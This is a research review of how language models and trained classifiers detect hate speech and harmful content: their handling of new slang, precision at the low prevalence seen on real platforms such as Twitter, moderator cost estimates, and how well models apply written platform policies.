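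Some of the scores are also inconsistent. In a breakdown of context understanding by platform, every model scored higher in all three categories than on context overall. The category scores average within a point of the scores for basic meaning, so they probably measure basic meaning instead. GPT-4 scored 72.4% on openly harmful expressions, 45.6% on disguised harassment and 38.2% on expressions that had become harmful over time. An average of these should be well above its overall score of 38.4%. The order of difficulty was the same for all four models and is plausible, but the exact figures should be treated with caution.

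The paper doesn't name the versions of Claude and Gemini or give any model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Parents scored 31% on expressions less than three months old, but the paper reports no such figure for the models. The study therefore can't show how many of the models' errors involved slang too new to be in their training data.

### Words newer than the training data

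Kim and colleagues tested 21 models on about 2,500 Korean words first recorded in 2020 or later, and compared each word's date with each model's cutoff. Another language model judged whether each definition was exactly right. Given only the word, the 13 commercial models correctly defined 34.7% of the words from before their cutoffs and 11.1% of the later ones. Of these models, Gemini 3 Flash did best on the later words, at 25.8%. Some correct answers on later words are probably guesses from the word's parts. The recorded dates can also be late, since a word may circulate before anyone finds it in print.

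The low score on older words shows that a word can predate the cutoff and still be too rare for the model to learn. In a closer analysis of five models, each defined only 13% to 30% of the words from its own cutoff year. New words have had little time to appear in training text. The models did better on words with more recorded mentions and, among words with the same number of mentions, on older ones.

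Training cutoffs are also uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which estimates cutoffs by testing models' knowledge, lists four dates for Claude Sonnet 4: January 2025 from the developer, April 2024 from the model's own answer, and February 2023 and December 2024 from the test. Even when the stated cutoff is accurate, the training data is old by the time people use the model. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, and OpenAI released the model eleven months later.

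Words are much easier for models to define when their parts reveal their meaning. Claude Sonnet 5 defined 51% to 62% of such words from before its cutoff, depending on the subject, but only 5% to 8% of opaque ones. Abbreviations and blends were especially hard because they drop parts of the original words. Models will probably struggle with young people's slang for this reason, since Ishita and Mamidi (2025) identify extreme shortening as one of three main patterns in Generation Alpha's language. The other two are the use of words as new parts of speech and shifts in meaning that come from digital culture.

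For moderation, how a model classifies a post containing an unknown word matters more than whether it can define the word. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* with GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took 80 tweets that used drug slang and 80 that used the same words in other senses, and replaced those words with names of Pokémon characters. Before the change, the models classified at least 90% of the tweets correctly. Afterwards, average precision was still 0.981 but average recall was only 0.587, so the models raised almost no false alarms but missed about 33 of the 80 drug-related tweets.

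This suggests that new code words mostly help violating posts escape detection. The test doesn't show how many of the missed tweets a person would have caught, because nobody showed the altered tweets to people, and some may have contained no other clue. Pokémon names also have an innocent meaning. A new, friendly use of an old insult could instead cause wrongful removals.

### Known words in real posts

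The same researchers found that models can use context well when they have learned both meanings of a word. "Smack" can mean heroin, but an annotator judged only 28 of 5,895 sampled tweets containing the word to be about opioids. GPT-5 found 25 of them and flagged five other tweets, all of which the annotator had marked as unsure. For "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a makeup brand, the four models' F1 ranged from 0.82 to 0.97.

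These results are much better than the context scores in the Generation Alpha study, for several possible reasons. Most of the models were newer, and they saw whole posts and reasoned about each one before labeling it. The task may also have been easier, because a tweet's wording usually shows whether it is about makeup or drugs, while praise and mockery of the same gamer can share nearly every word.

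Errors caused by outdated meanings are harder to isolate. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), in *Hatevolution*, give the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult. They had 20 models label Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022, and most of the other models' scores also fell. The researchers argue that models rely too heavily on older associations. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so if they are right, it had probably seen the newer meanings but gave them too little weight.

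Most of GPT-4o's decline has a simpler explanation. FLAN-T5-small, another model in the test, appears to have labelled every post harmless. If *p* is the share of hateful posts, such a model's F1 on harmless posts is

F1 = 2(1 − *p*) / (2 − *p*)

Its scores of 0.671 for 2017 and 0.828 for 2022 imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%. This drop alone lowers F1 on hateful posts, because precision falls as hateful posts become rarer. Given these shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both years. It flagged roughly 31% of the harmless posts from 2017 and 36% of those from 2022. The scores suggest that the 2017 sample had only about 120 posts, and if so, this difference could easily be chance. Newer language therefore doesn't seem to have made GPT-4o miss more hate, though it may have affected other models.

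A second experiment measures the effect of new words more directly. It uses sentence pairs from *NEO-BENCH* (2024), an English benchmark. One sentence in each pair has an ordinary word, and the other has a new word with the same meaning. Both sentences should get the same label, but GPT-4o labeled them differently in 9.4% of 341 pairs. The experiment didn't include ordinary synonyms, which might also have changed some of these labels.

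### Adding examples, definitions and search results

A model can also learn about a new word from its prompt. Kim and colleagues gave three recent models either one sentence that used the word or access to web search. The table shows the share of definitions that were exactly correct. The three middle columns cover words newer than each model's cutoff, between 46 and 55 words per model.

| Model | New words, word alone | New words, one sentence | New words, web search | Older words, word alone |
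|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 23% | 42% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% | 32.9% |

With search, all three models did better on new words than they had on older words without it. Search eliminated about 61% of GPT-5.6's and Claude's failures to give an exact definition, and 44% of Gemini's. Another 17% to 23% of the definitions were partly right. Because the test used so few words, the margin of error is more than 10 percentage points either way. Of the 46 words that were new to all three models, nine still had no exact definition from any model after a search. For two of those nine, an example sentence had been enough for at least one model.

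Real slang may benefit less. The benchmark includes only words that its makers could date, often from web search results, so information about them was usually available online. A term that a small group uses in private chats may have no explanation online.

Example posts help even without a search engine. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 1,127 Chinese buzzwords with about 31 real posts for each. On words that GPT-4o couldn't define unaided, the posts and the best prompting method raised its accuracy from 1.55 to 2.71 on a scale from 1 to 5. On words it already knew, accuracy rose from 3.11 to 3.75. They conclude that models depend too much on having seen a word before. But they counted a word as known if the model could define it unaided, so some "known" words may have been easy to guess.

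The choice of posts also matters. For example, the buzzword "gutlessness fee" expresses workers' dissatisfaction with pay that is too low for their effort. A post in which someone only asks what the term means doesn't help to explain it. More posts generally led to better definitions, but the useful ones are hard to pick out without already knowing what the word means.

A platform could also put a glossary in the prompt. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) does this for the slang of individual Reddit communities and tells the model to ignore terms that a post uses literally. The model needs this instruction because slang terms often have other meanings. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (Denitto and Savoldi, 2026) searched example sentences from Urban Dictionary for queer slang terms, and 57.6% of the 3,184 matches had an unrelated meaning. "Tea", for example, can mean gossip but often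 means the drink.

*CNeo-Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on 4,759 new Chinese words and found that models sometimes described a word correctly but then failed a task that required working with it. Labelled examples in the prompt didn't fully solve the problem.

Somebody also has to keep the glossary up to date. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a hate speech system that collects definitions of derogatory terms from an online dictionary, but *NEO-BENCH* points out that dictionaries are slow to add new words. Finding new words automatically is possible but laborious. Kim and colleagues extracted 3.9 million candidates from 12.8 million documents, had language models check the 2,000 most promising, and accepted 386 as new words. Mehta and Giunchiglia recommend consulting young users regularly, which could reveal new meanings before they reach a dictionary.

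Coded hateful language is a harder case because its users want outsiders to misunderstand it. They can choose words with common innocent meanings and switch to others once moderators notice. A glossary entry helps only after somebody has noticed the code, and it may cause false positives when people use the word in its ordinary sense.

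## Hate speech detection on one day of Twitter

In most of the earlier tests, between 13% and 67% of the posts were hateful or harmful. On a real platform the share is usually below 1%, so a detector that looks accurate in a test can be wrong about nearly every post it flags. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *HATEDAY*, using 240,000 tweets sampled at random from those posted on 21 September 2022. They scored detectors by average precision, which is high if a detector ranks hateful posts above the others. The score was 87.2% on HateCheck's artificial sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the day's tweets.

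### A random sample of tweets

Tonneau and colleagues started with all public tweets from a 24-hour period, about 375 million including retweets. They left out the retweets and drew twelve samples of 20,000 tweets. Eight samples each cover one language: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. The other four cover countries where English was the main language on Twitter: India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. The country samples are less representative because only about a quarter of users had profiles that revealed their country.

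Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided the label. A hateful tweet attacks people for a protected characteristic such as religion or ethnicity, or encourages violence against them. An offensive tweet is abusive or profane without attacking a protected group. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

In November 2025 the researchers released a larger version of *HateDay*. According to its dataset page, it has 540,000 tweets, and every tweet labelled hateful was rechecked. It also separates hate under Twitter's own policy from a broader category that includes political hate. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used the policy label in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter* and found that hateful tweets averaged 0.29% across languages. Much of the difference from the earlier 0.7% probably comes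 from the narrower definition and the rechecking.

When only 0.29% of tweets are hateful, researchers have to label about 340,000 randomly sampled tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones, so most datasets use a shortcut such as searching for slurs. But a random sample shows how common hate is, and it includes the ordinary conversation that a detector must not flag.

### How precision depends on prevalence

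Suppose a detector with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* judges *N* posts, and a share *p* of them is hateful. It makes *Npr* correct flags and *N*(1 − *p*)*f* wrong ones, so

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table shows the result per 1,000 posts for a detector with *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1.

| Prevalence | Hateful posts | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
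|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 50 | 88.9% |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 90 | 47.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |
| 0.7% | 7 | 5.6 | 99.3 | 5.3% |
| 0.29% | 2.9 | 2.3 | 99.7 | 2.3% |

The detector is equally good in every row, and only the share of hateful posts changes.

Rewriting the formula as odds shows what a detector would need to do better:

precision / (1 − precision) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] · [*r* / *f*]

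At a prevalence of 0.29%, the odds that a random post is hateful are 1 to 344. A flag multiplies those odds by *r*/*f*, where *r* is recall and *f* is the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged. The ratio is 8 for this detector, so a flagged post has odds of 1 to 43. For half of all flags to be correct, the ratio would have to be 344, which at 80% recall means wrongly flagging only about one harmless post in 430.

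The best models are far from this on difficult memes. On the COVID-19 memes, *r*/*f* was about 4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 3 for GPT-5.5. Those figures don't directly apply to a platform, where most posts are small talk that no model would mistake for hate. The formula predicts precision on new data only if recall and the false positive rate stay the same, and both usually change.

### Why keyword datasets overstate performance

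*Hate Lingo* (2018) shows how much a filtered collection can differ from a day of Twitter. It gathered tweets containing explicit expressions from Hatebase, a database of hateful terms, and filtered them further. Annotators judged 95.6% of a sample from one of the resulting datasets to be hate speech. A detector that flagged every tweet in such a collection would still have high precision.

A keyword search also selects the hate that is easiest to detect. Every hateful post it finds contains a word on the list, so a model can do well by learning the list. Hateful posts without those words never enter the dataset, so missing them doesn't lower a model's score. The list also affects which groups appear as targets. *HATEDAY* found that academic datasets emphasize different target groups from those Twitter users attack most often, so detectors trained on these datasets learn from an unrepresentative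 mix of targets.

*HATEDAY* tested Perspective and other classifiers trained to detect abuse or hate speech. It also tested two general language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Cohere's Aya 23 8B, zero-shot.

The fall in average precision from 87.2% to 9.4% exaggerates how much worse the detectors rank real tweets. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each hateful post, counting down from the highest score. If the only two hateful posts rank first and fourth, the precision values are 1/1 and 2/4, and their mean is 75%. A random ranking scores roughly the share of posts that are hateful. That would be over 60% on HateCheck, where 18 of the 29 tests consist of hateful sentences, and about 0.7% on the tweets. The detectors therefore scored less than one and a half times chance on HateCheck and about 13 times chance on Twitter. One could compare ranking ability alone by using AUROC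 or by giving both datasets the same share of hateful posts. Even so, 9.4% is closer to what a platform would experience.

Prevalence doesn't explain the differences between languages. On the larger version of the dataset, Tonneau and colleagues compared Perspective with popular open classifiers, all trained for the task, and Perspective did best in every language.

| Language | Hateful tweets among 30,000 | Prevalence | Perspective's average precision |
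|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 31% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 2% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 28% |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 8% |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 12% |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 11% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 8% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 21% |

Turkish has the second-highest prevalence of hate speech and by far the lowest score, only four times what chance would give. Training a model to detect hate speech doesn't guarantee that it will do so well. The score for English is surprisingly low given that it is the most researched language, though 58 hateful tweets are too few for a precise estimate.

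### Insults that the rules allow

Many of the detectors' worst mistakes were tweets that were offensive but not hateful. On average, these made up 38% of the 0.5% of tweets that the best trained detectors scored as most hateful. Offensive and hateful tweets share much of their vocabulary and tone and often differ only in the target. Twitter's policy allows calling a referee a disgusting idiot, but not saying the same of everyone from the referee's country. Insults that aren't hateful are also much more common on Twitter than in curated datasets, so a benchmark with few of them underestimates the false positive rate. Raising the threshold for flagging helps little, because these tweets get some of the highest scores.

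The 38% figure alone doesn't prove that the detectors failed. The top 0.5% of a 30,000-tweet sample is 150 tweets, but the average sample contains only 88 hateful ones. Even a perfect ranking would fill the other 62 places with something else, likely insults. The detectors' ranking of most hateful tweets below the top 150 is stronger evidence of failure. Only about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% (960 tweets).

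Other false positives quoted hate speech or mentioned it without endorsing it, the same problem that Gligorić and colleagues found with counterspeech. Tonneau and colleagues also searched the full day's tweets for nine phrases that explicitly call for killing members of a protected group, in English, French, German and Spanish. They judged only five of the 90 matches to be genuine. They don't describe the other 85, but many presumably quoted or condemned such calls.

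### A newer model on the same tweets

The 2026 study also tested zero-shot use of GPT-5.1, a leading general model of late 2025. It had high recall but very low precision. The researchers conclude that neither GPT-5.1 nor the trained detectors can moderate hate speech reliably without people.

A model can recognize hate well and still have very low precision, as GPT-5.1 does here, because hateful posts are so rare. Suppose a model catches 90% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Its precision would be 98% on a balanced benchmark but 12% at Twitter's prevalence of 0.29%.

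The prompt may also have caused some of the false positives. It instructed GPT-5.1 not to flag posts that were merely offensive, political or profane, which addresses the trained detectors' main weakness, but it also defined hate speech to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group. The annotators applied Twitter's narrower rule against direct attacks and incitement, so giving the model their full guidelines would be a fairer test. Because the researchers had GPT-5.1 answer only 0 or 1, they also couldn't raise a threshold to reduce false positives, as they could with the trained detectors.

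Models released since then may do better, but at this level the labels start to limit the score. The researchers rechecked tweets that at least one annotator had called hateful, but not those that all three had passed. If the annotators overlooked just one hateful tweet in every 1,000, a perfect detector would flag 3.9 tweets per 1,000, but only 2.9 of them would count as correct, giving a measured precision of 74%.

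### What Twitter removed

In February 2023, five months after the tweets appeared, Tonneau and colleagues checked which were still online. Of the 706 hateful tweets in the eight language samples, 20.4% were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6%. The other 11.8% had been deleted individually, and Twitter's data doesn't show whether the company or the user deleted them. The platform therefore removed between 8.6% and 20.4% of the hateful tweets. Violent hate, such as calls to exterminate a group, disappeared at about the same rate (12 of 60 tweets).

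Twitter acted on scams and adult content much more often than on hateful tweets. About 56% of scam tweets and 50% of tweets with adult content had disappeared. After adjustment for features of the tweet and account, scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to be gone than neutral tweets, and tweets with adult content were 17 points more likely. The difference for hateful tweets was close to zero, and the researchers conclude that Twitter didn't remove hate at a higher rate than neutral content.

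That conclusion is slightly too strong. In the four country samples, hateful tweets were about 6 percentage points more likely to disappear than others. Across the eight languages, Twitter suspended 8.4% of the accounts that had posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of the rest, but Arabic distorts this comparison. Twitter suspended only 12% of the hateful Arabic accounts and 27% of the other Arabic accounts. In the remaining seven languages, the rates were 8.0% for hateful accounts and 5.6% for the rest. Posting hate apparently raised the risk of suspension a little, though more than nine in ten hateful accounts stayed online.

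The collectors saved each tweet about ten minutes after it appeared, so the data exclude anything Twitter had already blocked or deleted, and the true removal rate may be higher. Elon Musk bought Twitter a month after the sample day and later reinstated some suspended accounts. The researchers found 31 of those accounts in their data, none with a hateful tweet, so the reinstatements can't explain the low removal rate. The figures don't show why so much hate stayed up. Twitter's models may have missed it, or they may have detected it and the company didn't act.

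### How much work is left for reviewers

A detector that is too imprecise to delete posts can still save reviewers a lot of time. If half of the hateful tweets are in the top 3.2% of scores, a reviewer who reads only those finds about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 340 when reading at random. Finding more of the hateful tweets takes disproportionately more reading. In *HATEDAY*, reviewers had to read about 10% of all tweets, or millions a day, to find over 80% of the hateful ones.

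The 2026 study simulated such a system. If *M* moderators each review *s* tweets an hour for *h* hours a day, and every tweet needs *k* reviewers, the number of tweets they finish per day is

*Msh* / *k*

The main version assumes that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that each tweet needs three reviewers, so each moderator adds about 267 fully reviewed tweets a day. The system ranks tweets by the detector's score times log(1 + *e*), where *e* is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. A tweet with a fairly low score that is spreading fast can therefore rank above a higher-scoring tweet with no engagement.

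Ordering tweets by engagement helps because two thirds of the hateful tweets had received no engagement in those ten minutes, while 11% of them attracted 80% of the engagement. The table shows how much it would cost to reach two goals in all eight languages, as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Moderators | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
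| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% of revenue |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 100 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 200 | 4,442 | 2.8% |

Reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets takes only 23% more moderators than preventing 80% of the engagement with them, but it costs twice as much, because many of the extra moderators would work in English, for which the study assumes the highest wage. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, and assuming 31% of their work concerned hate speech, the system would prevent 24.5% of the engagement on average. It would prevent a meaningful share in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

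The simulation assumes that reviewers recognize every hateful tweet they read. This is optimistic, because the annotators agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several people, was 0.50). Of the 423 hateful tweets for which the study reports a count of the annotators' original votes, 169 had originally been called hateful by only one of the three annotators. Three moderators voting by majority would have let those tweets through. The simulation also ignores harmless tweets that reviewers remove by mistake.

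The study also leaves unclear how much future engagement the system would prevent. The simulation uses the first ten minutes of engagement both to choose which tweets to review and to measure how much engagement the review prevents, but that engagement would already have happened by the time a moderator could act. The result is a good guide to how much engagement review would prevent only if tweets that are popular in the first ten minutes also attract most of the later attention. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. With view counts over several days, researchers could calculate how much exposure remained when each review took place.

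Tonneau and colleagues argue that platforms can afford this work because it costs less than the largest fines regulators can impose. The main estimate of 7.9% of revenue, about $400 million a year, is below the British maximum of 10% but above the European Union's 6%. Neither regulator covers all eight languages, so the 1.3% estimate for English alone is a fairer comparison with the British limit. But a company would compare the cost with the fine it expects rather than the maximum. In December 2025, X (formerly Twitter) received the first fine under the EU's Digital Services Act, which was €120 million.

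### One day, one platform and few hateful tweets

News events can change both how much hate people post and whom they attack, so the prevalence and mix of targets on a single day may be unusual. The conclusion about precision depends much less on the day. If hate were five times as common, at 1.45% of tweets, the detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would still have a precision of only about 11%.

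Repeating the study would be hard. *Just Another Day on Twitter*, from the German social science institute GESIS, describes how researchers used to share lists of tweet IDs, which others could use to download the tweets. That access has ended, so the only way to get the data is to ask the original collectors for a full copy, which Twitter's terms forbid them to share.

The small number of hateful tweets reduces precision most for individual languages. With 32 hateful tweets in the Portuguese sample, the 95% margin of error on a recall of 80% is about 14 percentage points, and the prevalence of hateful tweets in Portuguese could be from about 0.08% to 0.15%. Perspective's relatively good score in Portuguese may therefore be due to chance. Pooling the eight languages gives 706 hateful tweets and reduces the margin on recall to 3 points.

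Results from Twitter may also not apply to platforms where people post mostly pictures. The annotators and the detectors worked only with a tweet's text. If a user posted a hateful meme with the words "so true", the annotators would have labelled it neutral, and a model that did the same would have been scored as correct. The study therefore probably underestimates how much hate people posted that day, and it can't show how well any detector would find hateful memes among ordinary posts.

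## Models given a written moderation policy

GPT-5.1 judged tweets under a broader definition of hate speech than the annotators used, and the four leading models in the COVID-19 test had only a nearly circular definition of harm. Putting the platform's whole policy in the prompt helps. On posts from Bluesky, a social network, detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and brought their judgments closer to people's. But models still often fail to apply the policy's exceptions, and two models can apply the same policy differently.

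### How RuleSafe-VL takes a policy apart

In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well VLMs apply stated rules. They collected 186 statements from the public policies of platforms such as Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, and condensed them into 24. These cover nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injuries, but not hate speech.

Experts then split each statement into "atomic" rules, the smallest conditions that can be checked separately. Suppose a policy prohibits images of sexual violence unless the user is condemning it. The ban is a content rule, and the exception for condemnation is a justification rule that overrides it. Context rules concern the setting, such as whether the audience includes children. A rule can override another rule, determine whether it applies, make it stricter or looser, or have no effect on it. The benchmark has 93 atomic rules and 92 labelled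 relations between them.

The team matched these rules with 2,166 image-text pairs. Of these, 918 contain enough information for a verdict. The other 1,248 are underdetermined, because a missing fact about the audience or purpose could change the verdict. For example, an anatomical picture might be allowed in a medical lesson but not in a post aimed at children.

The benchmark scores four steps separately: identifying which atomic rules a case satisfies, identifying the relations between the rules, determining whether the case is decidable, and giving a verdict on an underdetermined case once the prompt supplies the missing fact. The table shows macro-F1 for these steps. The last column shows the share of cases for which a model gave the right verdict in every context supplied.

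| Model | Rules satisfied | Relations | Decidable or not | Verdict in context | All contexts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.6 | 62.6 | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.0 | 37.1 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 59.8 | 35.2 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 33.2% |
| LLaVAGuard-7B, trained for safety | 55.9 | 4.7 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 13.8% |
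| Two human experts, average | 91.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 84.2% |

The experts judged a sample of 450 cases using the same instructions the models were given. They were trained in this kind of work, so some of their lead may come from knowing the annotators' conventions.

The labels may slightly favour Claude. GPT-5.5 and a Claude 4.6 model each judged every case twice, and experts reviewed the cases where the four judgments differed. The four judgments agreed on roughly half the benchmark, and experts audited only 300 of those cases.

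### Where the models go wrong

The scores don't establish Lu and colleagues' claim that the relations between rules are the main bottleneck. The best model scored about 65 on both relations and decidability, but relations have four types, while decidability is a yes-or-no question on which a coin flip would score 50. Naming relations correctly also seems to matter little for the verdicts. Gemini was best at it, far ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B, but Qwen more often got every context right.

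Gemini and GPT-5.4 were both poor at identifying posts that need more information, and their decidability scores overstate this ability. Gemini recognized only 8% of the underdetermined cases and missed 9% of the decidable ones. GPT-5.4 recognized 25% of the underdetermined cases but missed 19% of the decidable ones. The prompt may have contributed, because it told models not to answer "underdetermined" just because some fact could theoretically be missing. Listing the atomic rules and their relations in the prompt raised InternVL3.5-8B's score by 5.5 points, the largest gain, and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8.

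The verdicts in context are the most relevant to moderation. The scores suggest that each case in this part of the test came in two versions, one that the policy allows and one that it prohibits. Let *a* be the share of allowed versions that a model judged correctly, *b* the share of prohibited versions, and *c* the share of cases where it got both right. Then

share of cases with the same verdict on both versions = *a* + *b* − 2*c*

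Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in about 65% of cases (63.1 + 71.4 − 2 × 34.7) when the audience or purpose changed, even though the policy required a different one. The figures for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen3-VL-8B are between 63% and 69%.

When the models gave both versions of an item the same verdict, Claude chose "compliant" and "non-compliant" about equally often, while Qwen nearly always chose "non-compliant". InternVL3.5-8B leaned even further toward "non-compliant", judging 99.5% of the prohibited versions correctly but only 22.4% of the allowed ones. When the stated purpose was public safety, it was right 7% of the time. On a platform, such a model would remove first-aid videos and warnings about dangerous products.

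Every RuleSafe-VL prompt included the policy, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much the policy helped. It also doesn't test verdicts on the 918 decidable cases, the ones a model could settle alone. A model might decide most of them correctly even though it has trouble with exceptions.

### More policy detail on real posts

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, varied how much of the policy the prompt included. They collected 4,000 Bluesky posts, including 1,000 drawn at random, and labelled them by hand under Bluesky's rules. The shortest prompt gave only the names and descriptions of the labels, in 242 words. Longer prompts added the reasons behind the policy, detailed rules and exceptions, or both. The prompt with both was 3,014 words long. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' instructions, so the detailed rules came from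 Hive, the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels.

With only the label descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than the annotators did. Detailed rules made them more selective and raised F1 by up to 25%. This is good evidence that models can use a written policy, and that short definitions cause some of their false positives.

The table shows results on the random posts. All the models had the full policy.

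| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Mistral | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4, trained for safety | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Shieldstral, trained for moderation | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that general models can substantially outperform Bluesky's system. The models clearly found more of the posts that the annotators considered violations, but the recall figures are consistent with only 24 such posts, of which Gemini caught 16 and Bluesky's system caught 3. With a sample this small, the margin of error on Gemini's recall is about 19 percentage points either way.

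Gemini wrongly flagged about 13 of the other 964 posts, or 1.3%. With the same recall and this low false positive rate, its precision would be about 13% if hate speech made up only 0.29% of posts, as on Twitter. Hate speech may also be harder to recognize than the sexual content that several of Bluesky's labels cover.

Labelled examples can give a model much of the same guidance as rules. Gemini's F1 was 0.59 with ten typical posts per label instead of the detailed policy. But using examples nearly tripled the cost and made Gemma more than six times slower. Bluesky's policy is also fairly short. Meta's has 26,298 words by the same count, and the study doesn't show how well models would apply one that long.

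### Models trained to take any policy

Some developers train models specifically to apply a written policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with open weights. The model takes a policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). An ordinary moderation classifier isn't given the policy, so adding a rule requires retraining it on new labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and use it immediately.

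The model was trained to apply moderation policies, so this isn't zero-shot use of a general model. OpenAI developed the training method for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. The ability is meant to carry over to new policies, so a platform can use the model without labelling its own posts.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how often each model, given several policies at once, judged a text correctly under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, the general model it was built from 32.5%, the much larger GPT-5 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the report doesn't give the number of policies. If errors were independent, 46.3% would mean 86% accuracy on each policy with five policies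 and 93% with ten.

On two public datasets, the larger model scored about 2.5 F1 points higher than the model it was built from. OpenAI used its own policies for one dataset and a prompt adapted from them for the other. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the model handles a policy written by someone else.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard. The model is also too slow and expensive to run on every post, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner processes. The model's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy. It also accepts only text, so it can't classify a meme unless another program first describes the picture.

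Training for moderation doesn't always help. Shieldstral, a 2026 model that accepts images and is trained to take a policy at run time, flagged 34% of the random Bluesky posts, compared with 10% for the general Mistral model it is based on. Llama Guard, which was trained on one fixed set of safety categories, improved when given Bluesky's policy but still performed much worse than the general Llama 4. Both may be overly cautious because harm was far more common in their training data than on Bluesky, though Majumdar and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

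### When the author matters

Some rules depend on who is speaking. Meta's policy allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, if the intention is clear. A model given only the words can't apply this exception.

Davidson (2025), in *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, tested whether models can use such context. The study used conjoint experiments, which vary several features of an item at once to estimate the effect of each. The items were simulated social media posts that differed in features such as the slurs they contained and the demographic group of the post's author. Davidson compared the models' verdicts with human judgments in a study with 1,854 participants.

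The larger models agreed closely with people. In an earlier version of the work, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, GPT-4o considered the author's race when deciding whether a slur broke the policy, much as human annotators did. This is some of the best evidence for general models, because older classifiers are often criticised for wrongly removing reclaimed slurs.

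But Davidson also found biases related to demographics and particular words, especially in smaller models. Prompts could make the models more sensitive to context but couldn't make them ignore it. Some models relied heavily on visual signs of identity. A platform might therefore be unable to treat all authors alike, and a racist user might get more lenient treatment by using somebody else's photograph. A model that agrees with ordinary people may also fail to follow a policy, since people may excuse posts that the rules prohibit.

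### Seven systems, the same sentences

A platform that relies on a model's built-in standard for hate speech gets different results depending on the model. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems: moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). Its test set used the same 7,668 hostile sentences for each of 125 groups, 958,500 in total. Each sentence combined "all" or "some", a group, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call for action. Another 378,750 sentences were positive or neutral.

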